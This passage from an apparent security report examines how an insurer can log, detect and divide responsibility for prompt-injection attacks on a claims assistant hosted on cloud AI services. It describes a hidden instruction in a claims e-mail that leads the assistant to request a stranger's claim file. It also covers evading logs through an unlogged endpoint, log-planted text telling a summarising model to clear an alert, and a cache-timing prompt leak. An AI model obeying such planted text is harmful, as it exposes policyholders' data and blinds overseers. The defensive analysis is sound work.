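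Bedrock doesn't log model calls until the customer turns logging on. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the service then copies full requests and responses to the customer's S3 file storage, CloudWatch logs or both, within the same account and region. Each record includes the time, the model, the token totals and the identity that made the call. If all the clerks work through one assistant with one identity, the record won't show which clerk was involved. The insurer can add the clerk's number and the trace identifier in a metadata field, the only field the caller fills in. Someone who steals the assistant's credential could put false values there, so reviewers should trust the identity AWS records over anything in the metadata.

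The documented record has no separate field for a detector's verdict or the token sequence, so the insurer's application should log the verdict that Guardrails returns. Requests larger than 100 KB don't fit in the record, so AWS stores them as separate objects in S3. An insurer that prefers CloudWatch should still name an S3 location, because a long e-mail thread with attachments can exceed the limit.

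A more serious gap is that AWS keeps this type of log only for calls through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. It keeps none for calls to the same OpenAI-compatible interfaces through another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`. A developer could use `bedrock-mantle` by accident, or a thief could use it deliberately to avoid being logged. The insurer should block its applications from using any endpoint whose calls it can't log.

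Microsoft spreads the same information over several products. Foundry's default logs omit prompts and responses, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, a guide from Elastic, which sells log-analysis software. To get them, the customer has to place Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway product, in front of the model, as described in Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs*. The gateway splits messages over 32 KB into numbered pieces, accepts up to 2 MB per message, and gives the request and response a shared identifier so that a query can join them. If a streamed response is interrupted, the token count may be wrong or missing.

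Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes how a Defender for Cloud customer turns on the AI plan for a subscription and then decides separately whether alerts should include the suspicious passages. Without the passages, the insurer's security team would learn of an attack but have no text to judge it by. Even with them, the alert shows only the flagged segment, not the rest of the conversation, according to Appel, who writes a blog on Microsoft security. Another setting sends prompts and responses to Purview, Microsoft's data-governance product, which needs another licence.

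The fields for the end user, network address and application are optional, and Microsoft notes that a call with a misspelled field name still succeeds. One typo could therefore leave the insurer with months of alerts that don't identify the user.

Google Cloud's Model Armor writes its findings to the customer's log only if the customer has enabled logging. Anthropic offers a telemetry export, still in beta, in the open OpenTelemetry format. This format records each step of a task as a "span" and gives all the spans of one task the same trace identifier, which is close to what the insurer needs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that delivered data is subject to the retention rules of the service the customer chose to receive it.

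With any provider, including OpenAI, the insurer can log each request and response in its own application. This log can't include alerts that the provider doesn't share or text that the provider adds to the prompt.

### What Defender's alerts cover

Microsoft lists 17 alerts for AI applications and 12 for agents, and all 12 are still in preview. Some concern access, such as a connection from an address with a bad reputation. Others concern content, such as passwords in a response or a phishing link in a tool's output.

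The jailbreak alerts cover direct injection. Prompt Shields can also detect attacks in documents, but the list contains no general alert for them. The e-mail about the dented door might still trigger a narrower alert if it contained invisible characters or a known phishing link, or led to an unusual tool call. Otherwise, the insurer itself has to pass the document verdict from the service's response to its security team.

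The insurer should also set its own priorities. Microsoft rates an unusual tool call as low severity, although a request for a stranger's claim file is one of the clearest signs of an attack the insurer could get. Microsoft's ratings are also inconsistent. The official list rates invisible characters as high severity, while *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's own blog, rates them as medium.

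Prompt-based alerts depend on the content filter, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the product, so a change to the filter can affect them. One customer reported on Microsoft Q&A, the company's help forum, that Prompt Shields was blocking prompts but Defender raised no alerts. The report is unverified, but such a fault would be easy to miss because the insurer would also see no alerts in a week without attacks. Microsoft provides a notebook that safely triggers three of the alerts (jailbreak, phishing link and suspicious client software). The insurer could run it every week and check that all three arrive.

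### From records to detection

A single detector alert is weak evidence, since most alerts are false when attacks are rare. Several alerts about the same sender are stronger. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless e-mails, the chance that a harmless sender of *n* e-mails causes at least *k* alerts is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f* ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* e-mails from *n*. The table applies this to 10,000 harmless senders who each write ten e-mails a month, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns apply the same formula to an attacker who makes five attempts. The detection rates of 61% and 10% are those that Zhan, Fang and colleagues measured for one detector against fixed attacks and against adaptive attacks on one of their assistants.

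| Alerts needed for a review | Harmless senders reviewed per month | Attacker reviewed, 61% detection | Attacker reviewed, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 956 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 43 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% | 1% |

A threshold of two works for copied attacks but misses most attackers who adapt. The formula also assumes that alerts are independent, but a policyholder whose e-mail signature confuses the detector would trigger an alert with every message. The insurer should therefore count distinct texts rather than messages. An attacker can also use a new address each time, so the insurer can group refused calls by their target, such as a claim number or an outside recipient.

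Microsoft's alert for repeated requests flags high volumes of identical requests, which may be an attempt to run up the customer's bill. It wouldn't detect an attacker who rewords every attempt.

Grouping alerts by document finds attacks that grouping by user misses. Microsoft says the logs in Microsoft 365 Copilot distinguish an injection that a user typed from one in a file on SharePoint, its file-sharing service. If 40 of the insurer's clerks open the same repair estimate through the assistant, and the detector flags it each time, each clerk has only one alert, which is below a threshold of two. Grouping the log by document fingerprint instead shows 40 alerts for one document. These alerts show how far the document has spread, and one reviewer can settle them all at once, but they are not independent evidence because the detector normally gives the same text the same result.

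The trace identifier allows a better rule, which is to call someone immediately when the same e-mail triggers both the detector and a refused lookup. Suppose the assistant handles 5,000 e-mails a day, the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, and honest mistakes lead to a refused lookup in 0.5%. Reviewing every event would mean about 75 cases a day. If the errors are independent, both happen to the same harmless e-mail only 0.25 times a day (5,000 × 0.01 × 0.005), or once every four days. The insurer should still review a sample of the single events, because an e-mail worded to get past the detector produces only the refused lookup.

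### The provider's monitoring and the customer's

Providers monitor traffic mainly to find customers who break their terms. The insurer can appear to be one of them, since the hidden passage reaches the provider through the insurer's account. Once Microsoft has confirmed a certain level of abuse, it e-mails the customer and usually allows them to explain or fix the problem before it suspends access. An insurer with complete records could show that the text came from an outside sender and that its own code had refused the resulting calls.

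Only the provider, however, can notice an attacker who practises on a private account before writing to the insurer, and what it can detect depends on the data it keeps. Under a zero-retention contract, it stores no prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone. Those checks would not connect the requests of an attacker who refines one e-mail in a thousand steps.

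| Data | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| AWS: Bedrock call logs in the customer's account | until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
| Microsoft: prompts and outputs kept for abuse monitoring | up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: prompts and responses under zero retention | not kept after processing |
| Anthropic: ordinary API conversations | not kept by default |
| Anthropic: conversations with its most capable models | 30 days |
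| Anthropic: batch jobs | 29 days |
| Anthropic: conversations flagged by its safety systems | up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: the Activity Feed for compliance | 6 years |

Microsoft's figure comes from a February 2025 answer on its help forum. Even under zero-retention terms, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations, and OpenAI warns that some features still store application data. Microsoft says that detection may be less accurate for customers who have its human review switched off.

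### Zero retention and investigations

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued it had to analyse activity across requests, sessions and accounts to find sophisticated misuse. This argument applies to the insurer's stolen API key, because some of the cases Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. It found these cases hard to detect without monitoring the customers' traffic. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that they couldn't let a supplier store confidential data.

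Both companies have since proposed a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI says the customer has to provide the storage. Anthropic announced a similar system two weeks later, in which monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud account and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity.

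An insurer shouldn't assume from these announcements that it already has zero retention. Willing reports that eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5.1 without retention until Anthropic's new system was ready, but Anthropic still lists that model as requiring 30 days' retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. An insurer may also want to ask where the data is kept. For Claude Fable 5, AWS at first accepted only a retention mode called `provider_data_share`, whereas according to Anthropic's documentation the retained data stays within AWS's environment.

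A safety signal sent to the provider won't help the insurer reconstruct an incident, so under zero retention, the insurer's own log is probably the only complete account. That log is also a privacy risk, because claims e-mails mention injuries, addresses and bank accounts. To reduce the risk, the insurer could keep the structured record for a year and the text for 30 days, or longer for any e-mail under investigation. Legal duties may change these periods. If someone discovers the theft on day 45, the insurer will still have the sender, the fingerprint and the refused calls, but not the e-mail's text.

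The log also shouldn't hold unnecessary copies of the text. The application resends the conversation after every tool call, so if a task takes five model calls, a log of full requests can contain the same e-mail four or five times. Deleting one policyholder's data then means finding every copy. It is simpler to store the e-mail once and have each record refer to it.

Fingerprints need a secret key. Without one, anyone who obtained the log could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 100 million eight-digit claim numbers and look up the match. An outsider who lacks the key cannot test guesses this way, and the insurer can still find repeated texts.

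### Tampering

An intruder with enough permissions can switch the log off. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) is a ready-made detection rule that checks AWS's separate log of administrative actions for two commands, one that deletes Bedrock's logging configuration and one that overwrites it. Overwriting is harder to notice because logging continues, but the records may go to storage that the intruder controls. In that case, Elastic advises treating every prompt and response sent there as exposed. It also recommends giving only a few administrators permission to use either command. Planned migrations also trigger the rule, so someone has to check each alert against the list of approved changes.

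RAND includes tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs among its controls. One common method is to link the records in a chain. For each record *r*ᵢ, the log stores

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

where H is a function that turns any input into a short code and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous record. If an intruder changes or removes the refused lookup at 9:14, the codes from that point on no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the insurer should send the latest code to a separate account every few minutes.

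The chain protects records only after the log has received them. An intruder who takes over the application can make it write false records or none at all. The gateway, the application and the claims database should therefore each keep their own log, and the assistant should have no tool that can write to any of them. The insurer can also compare its log with the provider's bill. If it is paying for more tokens than the log shows, some calls have bypassed the log.

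### Hostile text in the log

A log of attempted attacks includes the attacker's text, so if the insurer's security team uses a language model to summarise alerts, that model also reads the hidden passage. Text written to steer a claims assistant may have no effect on the summarising model, but an attacker who expects a model to read the log can include instructions for it to classify the alert as harmless.

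Microsoft makes prompt evidence available in two of its portals and in connected partner products. It also explains how to export logged conversations as a dataset for testing models in Foundry. Each of these routes can bring logged text to a model that nobody had in mind when they set up the log.

The insurer should give an AI reader only fixed-format fields, such as the verdict, rule number and trace identifier, and leave the e-mail in its encrypted store for a person to read. If a model has to read the e-mail, it should receive the text as outside content and have no tools that close alerts, change rules or send mail. Fields that an application fills in also need a format check, since an end-user field that accepts any text can carry instructions. The insurer should be as cautious with summaries written by a model that has read the e-mail, because the hidden passage may have influenced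 them.

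## How providers and customers divide the work

When a company rents computers from a cloud provider, the two divide the security work, an arrangement called shared responsibility. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes AWS as responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer as responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its services, and outside auditors regularly test that protection. The customer's share depends on which service it uses and how sensitive its data is.

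According to Google Cloud, the division of security work depends on the type of service. A customer that rents basic computing power and storage does most of the work. A customer that rents a platform for building applications shares responsibility for application-level controls with the provider. When a customer uses finished software, the provider does most of the work. In all three cases, the provider looks after the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer looks after its data and decides who may use it.

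A managed AI service is usually a platform in this sense, because the insurer writes its own assistant but doesn't run the model. The scheme works best when each failure involves only one layer. The e-mail about the dented door involves two, because the insurer's code puts the e-mail into the prompt and the provider's model follows the instructions hidden in it.

### Shared responsibility for AI

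Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application assembles the prompt and connects the model to data and plugins, and usage covers what people do with the result. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it, though a provider may offer some controls as settings.

Microsoft says two of the layers need a safety system. The platform's safety system filters harmful inputs and outputs, and Microsoft builds it into its hosted OpenAI models. The application's safety system inspects the content that goes into the prompt and the traffic between the application and its plugins and data sources. The insurer has to build that system, possibly with a Microsoft product. Either system might catch the hidden passage, but Microsoft's description doesn't specify who is at fault if neither does.

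Microsoft also advises companies to "configure before customize", or start with a finished product such as Copilot, because it leaves them the least security work. EchoLeak showed that a finished product can also leak data through prompt injection, but Microsoft could fix that flaw for all customers at once.

AWS's *Prompt injection security* states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares this to its hosted databases, where it provides a secure engine but customers have to prevent SQL injection in their own code. It tells Bedrock customers to validate inputs, avoid string concatenation, restrict privileges and test their applications. It also offers Guardrails and, for agents, a preliminary step in which a model checks whether the user's input is safe, but customers have to turn both on.

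Google Cloud argues that dividing up duties is not enough, because cloud products keep changing and most breaches result from misconfiguration. Under its alternative, "shared fate", the provider supplies secure defaults and ready-made configurations, and helps customers get cyber insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) applies this to AI by listing, for each control, what Google does without any setup and what the customer should consider adding.

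However, Google Cloud makes customers of its agent platform responsible for securing, testing and monitoring their own applications. The list of duties doesn't cover prompt injection, so in practice the work is divided much as it is at AWS. Shared fate also depends on good defaults, and Model Armor's default for project-wide screening is weak because it only records threats and doesn't block them.

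The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, offers the most detailed division of responsibilities. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) builds on earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's and one that Manral proposed in 2023 for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. CoSAI criticises these models for recognising only two parties and for not assigning responsibility for training data or for the limits on agents. The framework uses five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and requires exactly one accountable party for each component.

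One of its examples is almost the insurer's case. A prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability as follows:

- The company that makes the model answers for its susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections such as isolation between customers, which limit the damage.
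- The application's developer answers for guardrails, input validation and access to data.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and handling incidents.

The insurer would be accountable for the last two because it both builds and operates its assistant. Unlike AWS, CoSAI also holds someone other than the customer accountable for the model obeying.

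CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule of one accountable party. One table lists the accountable party as "shared" for documents that an application retrieves on a managed platform, which is how the hidden passage arrives. Another table lists the usage layer on such a platform as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although, according to the legend, a provider offers no default controls for anything customer-owned.

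CoSAI also shifts accountability as an assistant becomes more independent, using a six-level scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. If a clerk approves every reply, the application's developer is accountable for the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant sends replies by itself and a clerk handles only exceptions, the supplier of the agent platform shares that accountability. An insurer that removes the approval step should therefore check whether its supplier agrees to share accountability.

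Some of the disagreement is about terminology. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) distinguishes responsibility (who performs a task), accountability (who must answer for the result) and liability (who bears the cost). The insurer can be responsible for checking every claim lookup while the model's maker remains accountable for how easily the model is fooled, but those roles don't determine who pays if a file is stolen.

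### What customers can deploy alone

It makes little sense to give a company a duty it can't carry out. Zhou and colleagues looked at 50 published defences and found that customers could deploy 20 of them without the provider's cooperation. These 20 work with the provider's interface as it is, by changing what the application sends, checking what comes back or controlling what the application does with it. The other 30 change the model or the software that runs it, which customers can't access.

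The overall count doesn't show the large differences between kinds of attacker. The table regroups the same 50 defences by the attacker they address. Two defences each address two attackers, so they appear twice.

| Attacker | Defences | Customer can deploy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants text in outside content | 10 | 7 |
| A user who can only send queries | 20 | 7 |
| The provider or a reseller | 20 | 6 |
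| Another customer or an eavesdropper who measures timing or traffic | 1 | 0 |
| A customer who uploads harmful training data to the provider | 1 | 0 |

Customers can deploy seven of the ten defences against indirect prompt injection, including spotlighting, CaMeL and Progent. This share supports AWS's position better than the overall figure does. The three that need the provider are StruQ, SecAlign and training on the instruction hierarchy, which all teach a general-purpose model to treat outside content differently. Jatmo is the only one of the seven that also retrains a model. It fine-tunes a model that has never learned to follow instructions, one task at a time, so it can't protect the general-purpose model the insurer rents.

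A defence that customers can deploy may not work. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated both spotlighting and DataSentinel, another of the seven. RobustRAG answers separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, which can prevent a few bad passages from determining the result. It wouldn't help in the dented door case, because the insurer has only one e-mail on the subject. For the insurer, the most useful of the seven defences are those that limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds.

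Customers can do much less to protect themselves from the provider. Five of the six defences available to them disguise or hold back sensitive parts of the prompt, and the sixth tests which model is answering. The insurer could replace policyholders' names, but the model would still have to read the description of an injury. The strongest guarantees come from cryptography or special hardware, but a customer can't adopt any of these ten defences on its own. Many are also impractical. One protocol that hides the prompt from the provider took about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters.

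The figure of 20 in 50 depends heavily on what Zhou and colleagues included. Eight of the 50 are protocols for the same cryptographic task, and counting them as one would change the result to 20 in 43. The team took only representative studies from research on model behaviour, which includes prompt injection, and covered 2025 and 2026 less completely. A second coder checked a quarter of the 120 studies, and the two coders agreed least on whether defences had faced adaptive attacks and whether customers could deploy them. Zhou and colleagues warn that their percentages describe only this sample. The count also gives every defence the same weight, so it doesn't mean customers can do 40% of the work.

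### Isolation between customers

Only the provider can keep customers apart on shared hardware, because a customer can't see who else is using the same machines or control how the serving software handles other customers' requests.

When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the serving software stores them in a key-value cache. If a later request begins with the same text, the software reuses the stored results and the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast answer can reveal that another customer recently sent the same text.

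This leak is dangerous because an attacker can confirm a secret piece by piece. Guessing an eight-digit claim number as a whole might take 100 million attempts, but 80 would be enough if the timing confirmed each digit separately. A real attack would take more effort because measurements are noisy, a cache may store blocks longer than one digit, and the attacker has to know the text before the number. But Zhou and colleagues report that an attack called PromptPeek reconstructed other users' prompts token by token in this way, using the cache sharing in two popular serving programs. Gu and colleagues also found such sharing when they audited commercial providers.

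The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each customer, but this loses the savings from sharing. SafeKV is designed to keep some of those savings by checking the content of each prompt and sharing only the entries it classifies as harmless. Zhou and colleagues report that it stopped over 94% of timing attacks on average. It reduced the extra delay before the first token by up to 40.58% compared with full isolation, and achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of a system with a separate cache for each user.

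SafeKV is the only one of the 50 defences that addresses this kind of attacker but, like other detectors, it protects only text it identifies as sensitive. It might miss a claim number next to a garage's address. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it, and its tests covered only open-source serving software.

Separate caches may be the better choice for a service with business customers. The insurer sends the same system prompt with every request, so it would still benefit from having its own cache. Zhou and colleagues want a definition of isolation that doesn't depend on judging content, and a separate cache for each customer comes close to that.

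The insurer can partly work around this by beginning its system prompt with a secret random string, so that no other customer can send a request with the same beginning. The insurer's own requests would still share their cached results. This method should work for caches that match the exact start of a prompt, but not for those that match by meaning, and it doesn't prevent other customers' requests from affecting the insurer's response times.

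Confidential computing protects data from the operator of the machine. The processor runs the model in an isolated area that even the provider's administrators can't read, and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software is running there. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, confidential computing slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and barely slowed large models processing long texts. The provider has to switch the feature on and let customers verify the attestation.

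Protecting the memory also doesn't solve the caching problem, because it doesn't change how quickly an answer starts. Zhou and colleagues found no study of whether a protected system that still shares prompt beginnings keeps them secret from other customers. The insurer should ask how the provider separates caches if it is worried about other customers, and ask for attestation if it is worried about the provider.

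### Responsibilities for each control

The table below divides the work by who can change each part of the system, assuming the insurer's own code runs the tools.

| Control | What the provider must build | What the customer must configure | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | a field for outside content that has no authority by default, and a model trained to respect it | put every e-mail and document in that field | place the same harmless instruction in each field and compare how often the model follows it |
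| Reserved tokens | encoding that never turns message text into a real marker | avoid interfaces that accept a finished prompt string | compare token counts with and without marker text |
| Format checks | rejection of unknown roles and wrong field types; output that follows a schema | rules for claim numbers and categories; conversation history kept on its own server | send malformed requests and altered histories |
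| Access and quotas | keys that customers can restrict and revoke; spending limits | who may use which model, and how much | try a revoked key and a forbidden model |
| Detectors | verdicts returned with each response, including a notice when screening didn't run | which text to scan, and whether to block or annotate | run stored ordinary e-mails and known attacks every week |
| Permission checks | a way to approve or refuse calls to tools on the provider's servers | which claims the assistant may open and where it may send mail | submit a forbidden call for every tool by hand |
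| Outgoing data | restrictions on links and images in interfaces the provider supplies | a short list of permitted hosts | try to load an image from an unlisted test server |
| Logging | records of verdicts, reserved tokens and skipped screening | turn logs on, set retention and pass on a trace identifier | trigger a test alert and compare the log with the bill |
| Isolation between customers | separate caches and memory | choose a dedicated deployment where necessary | measure whether a prompt from one account speeds up the same prompt from another |
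| Model identity | the contracted model, with notice of changes | fix the version where the service allows it | compare answers with a reference model or with earlier answers |

The customer has something to configure in every row, but it can't make up for a control the provider doesn't supply. For example, the insurer can put each e-mail in the right field, but that won't help if the model ignores the label.

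Some of the checks are also much weaker than others. Submitting a forbidden tool call shows clearly within minutes whether the service blocks it. A timing test can reveal a shared cache, but it can't prove that every cache is separate, because the insurer's two test accounts might run on different machines.

CoSAI lists documents to request from suppliers for duties that customers can't test. A model's maker should provide a description of the model (a model card), the results of attempts to attack it, and a list of its software components. A platform provider should supply a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether controls worked over a period of time.

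These documents can easily miss relevant risks. For example, if AWS considers prompt injection part of security "in" the cloud, an audit of security "of" the cloud need not cover it. The insurer should therefore also ask specific questions, such as whether the service encodes marker text as ordinary tokens and which customers share a cache.

### The dispute over prompt injection

AWS has a good case for leaving the final check to customers. A provider doesn't know which policyholder wrote an e-mail, which claims belong to that person or which recipients the insurer trusts. The permission checks that would block the theft of the claim file depend on these facts. No known training method makes a model immune to prompt injection, so a provider couldn't keep a promise to prevent it. Customers who believed such a promise might give their assistants more access than is safe.

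ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the customer to a driver, who is responsible for driving safely in a car that someone else built. On this view, an insurer that lets its assistant open every claim in the company is responsible for the risk created by that excessive access.

One objection to making customers responsible for part of the security work is that they can't fix some weaknesses themselves. An insurer using a managed service, for example, can't retrain the model or change how the tokenizer treats a forged marker, although Zhan and colleagues found that the tokenizer change alone prevents many attacks. AWS tells customers to sanitise text before passing it to Bedrock's interface "or tokenizer", but customers don't control the tokenizer.

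AWS's comparison with SQL injection also weakens its own argument. Customers can prevent SQL injection because databases accept parameterised queries. If a database vendor didn't offer them, it would be hard to blame customers for building queries by joining strings. AWS recommends parameterised queries on the same page, but they protect only the database behind an application. As David C points out, language models have no equivalent.

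Google employees Chuvakin and Rosenblatt have made a similar argument about cloud services in general. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud* quotes them objecting to providers that limit what customers can do to secure a system and then hold the customers responsible "even though the cloud provider can make changes to the system".

One improvement by the provider, such as training the model with SecPO, protects all its customers. If the provider doesn't make it, each customer has to defend against the same weakness from outside the service, which small customers may be unable to do.

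Both sides are right about different parts of the attack, and CoSAI's division of responsibility reflects this best. The provider should be accountable for how often its model follows instructions in text that arrives in the correct field, and the insurer for what a manipulated model can do. Nobody can reduce the provider's rate to zero, so to be accountable the provider must publish a measured success rate for adaptive attacks and lower it over time. The insurer can plan around a known rate of 9%, which is more useful to it than being told that prompt injection is its own problem.

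### Who should choose the defaults

A similar dispute concerns a service's default settings. Providers have sound reasons to leave some controls off. Detectors raise false alarms, add delay and cost money, and a company that only summarises its own reports would gain little from them.

Privacy is another reason. Curry and Beanish note that Google's platform doesn't log prompts and responses by default, apart from abuse monitoring. An insurer wouldn't want a new service to start storing claims e-mails before anyone had decided who may read them.

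The argument for safe defaults is that customers are much more likely to notice a control that is wrongly on than one that is wrongly off. Someone will probably complain within days if a control blocks a genuine e-mail. But if a control is off, for example because a customer forgot Bedrock's input tags, nothing appears wrong until an attack succeeds, and possibly not even then. Google Cloud's claim that misconfiguration causes most breaches suggests that such mistakes are common.

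The best default for a control depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Correct encoding and separate caches can always be on, because they don't block anything and customers gain nothing by choosing for themselves. A detector could start in annotate mode, which returns a verdict without stopping the request, so customers can learn their false-alarm rate before deciding what to block. The verdict has to be part of the response, because customers may not have turned on logging.

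Tools that can affect the outside world should refuse requests by default. If an assistant can't send mail until somebody names the permitted recipients, the developer will notice immediately, and the inconvenience will be brief. SiliconANGLE likewise makes the vendor responsible for tested defaults and reliable audit records, and leaves the customer to decide how much authority to delegate.

### Bug bounties

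A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report security flaws. A vendor may understandably exclude prompt injection from its programme to avoid paying repeatedly for evidence of a weakness it already knows about. Once the vendor fixes an ordinary flaw, the same report is no longer valid, but if an attacker can get a model to obey by rewording a text, every new wording could be a new report.

Researchers may have nowhere to report an injection that exposes a real flaw in the product. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction but also relied on a forwarding address that only Microsoft could fix.

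EchoLeak affected a finished product, so Microsoft was responsible for the application as well as the platform. CVE-2026-21520 is closer to the insurer's situation, because customers use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities shows that an attack on an agent built by a customer can count as a flaw in the vendor's product, although one case doesn't establish a rule.

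A sensible scope would include any flaw that customers can't fix, such as marker text that becomes a reserved token, a detector that skips requests without reporting it, a setting that has no effect, or a cached prompt that leaks to another customer. A researcher can reproduce each of these, and the vendor can confirm that a fix works. Reports that a model obeyed a new wording are better suited to a separate channel that supplies training examples. Before signing up, the insurer should ask where to send each kind of report, since it will probably find some in its own log.

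### When a reseller stands in between

Many customers buy a model from a company that didn't make it, which divides the provider's duties between two companies. AWS's *Security*, a page in its guide to building AI applications, states that AWS hosts all of Bedrock's models on its own infrastructure and that their makers can't see prompts or service logs. This is good for the insurer's privacy, but it also means that only AWS could notice someone who practises attacks on a model through Bedrock, even though CoSAI holds the model's maker accountable for its susceptibility to them.

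The division of work can differ between sellers of the same model family. When Microsoft sells Claude, Anthropic runs the model and so controls the tokenizer, whereas AWS hosts Claude on Bedrock. A general rule such as AWS's may also have exceptions, as the special data-retention mode for Claude Fable 5 suggests. The insurer therefore has to ask, for each model and seller, who encodes the text, who runs the detectors and who can read the logs.

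With open-weight models, one company develops the model and any number of others can host it. CoSAI treats the developer and the host as separate parties and expects the host to validate inputs. A host that runs vLLM with unsafe settings can let forged markers through, however well the developer trained the model. The developer's published test results don't apply to that host unless it encodes text in the same way.

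Some resellers only relay requests and don't run the model. They can see every prompt and response. If they convert requests between formats, they might also move a document from its own field into the user's message, or drop a detector's verdict from the response. The insurer should run the checks in the table through the reseller's interface, because results from the maker's own interface may not apply.

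A relay can also substitute a cheaper model. Customers can test for this with the statistical method from Gao and colleagues' audit, which compares the service's answers with those of the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median detection rate was 77.4% across different kinds of alteration, so a single test can easily miss an alteration. For a closed model, the insurer has no original weights and can only compare new answers with older ones, which would reveal a later substitution but not one in place from the start.

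Bills are even harder to verify. Models that reason before answering often produce more than ten times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and the customer pays for both. If the insurer gets a 300-token answer and a bill for 3,300 tokens, it can't tell whether the model generated the other 3,000. In tests, a method called CoIn detected up to 94.7% of manipulated counts, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

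A reseller also makes incidents harder to investigate. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service and leaves the customer's side to the customer. An e-mail with injected instructions can involve both sides and the model's maker. The insurer has the e-mail and the refused lookup, the host may have the token IDs, and only the maker can retrain the model. Unless they agree in advance who keeps which records, the host may delete the token IDs before the insurer asks for them.

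SiliconANGLE recommends settling these handoffs before an agent goes into use, including who may stop it and who decides that work can resume. After restoring a database, the insurer still has to work out which of the night's replies and payments were legitimate. CoSAI's plan for introducing its framework includes exercises with suppliers. In one, the insurer could send its assistant an e-mail containing a harmless planted instruction, then ask the reseller, the host and the model's maker for their records of it.

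## What standards, contracts and laws require

The insurer can ask its provider to encode marker text safely or to report when a detector was down, but whether the provider has to agree depends on whether the request is based on guidance, a standard, a contract or a law. Guidance binds nobody unless a contract or regulator adopts it. An auditable standard binds an organisation that claims to meet it, though in practice only as far as somebody checks. A contract binds the companies that sign it, and a law binds everyone who falls under its definitions.

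### Guidance

Version 2 of Microsoft's cloud security benchmark lists recommended controls for organisations that run systems on its Azure cloud platform, including seven for AI. Under AI-2, the customer should screen prompts with a moderation service, reject malformed input, and enforce rate limits and schema validation at the gateway. Microsoft overstates the effect of these gateway controls when it says they prevent prompt injection. The hidden passage in the e-mail about the dented door, for example, would pass any schema that accepts text.

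AI-3 covers spotlighting and system prompts that tell the model to ignore contradictory user input. AI-4 would help the insurer more, because it calls for short-lived credentials and a list of the actions each tool may take, with all others blocked by default. AI-6 calls for logs of user inputs, model outputs, API calls and data access, with user IDs and times. Microsoft rates all of these as "must have", so the ratings don't help a customer with a small budget decide where to start.

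The benchmark also maps each control to other catalogues, but these mappings need checking. Microsoft maps AI-2 to three controls in SP 800-53, the US government's security catalogue. These cover malicious code, system monitoring and user accounts, but the mapping omits SI-10, the control for input validation. An auditor who relied on the mapping could examine the insurer's user accounts without testing its input checks.

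NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its SP 800-53 security controls to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a particular use and explain how to apply them. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The paper describes these uses but leaves the clauses on input handling and logging to the individual overlays. Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, but a private insurer can choose whether to.

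RAND's catalogue gives each control an identifier and describes it in one sentence. For products that outsiders use, IE.IV-1 calls for strict input validation, IE.NSAP-1 for gateways and network segmentation, and IE.SML-1 for regular monitoring of how people use the model. The input control includes filtering "harmful or sensitive data inputs". The insurer can't apply this literally because claims e-mails often describe injuries and include bank details. RAND also recommends a bug bounty for jailbreaks and expects it to help with prompt injection, whereas some vendors exclude such reports.

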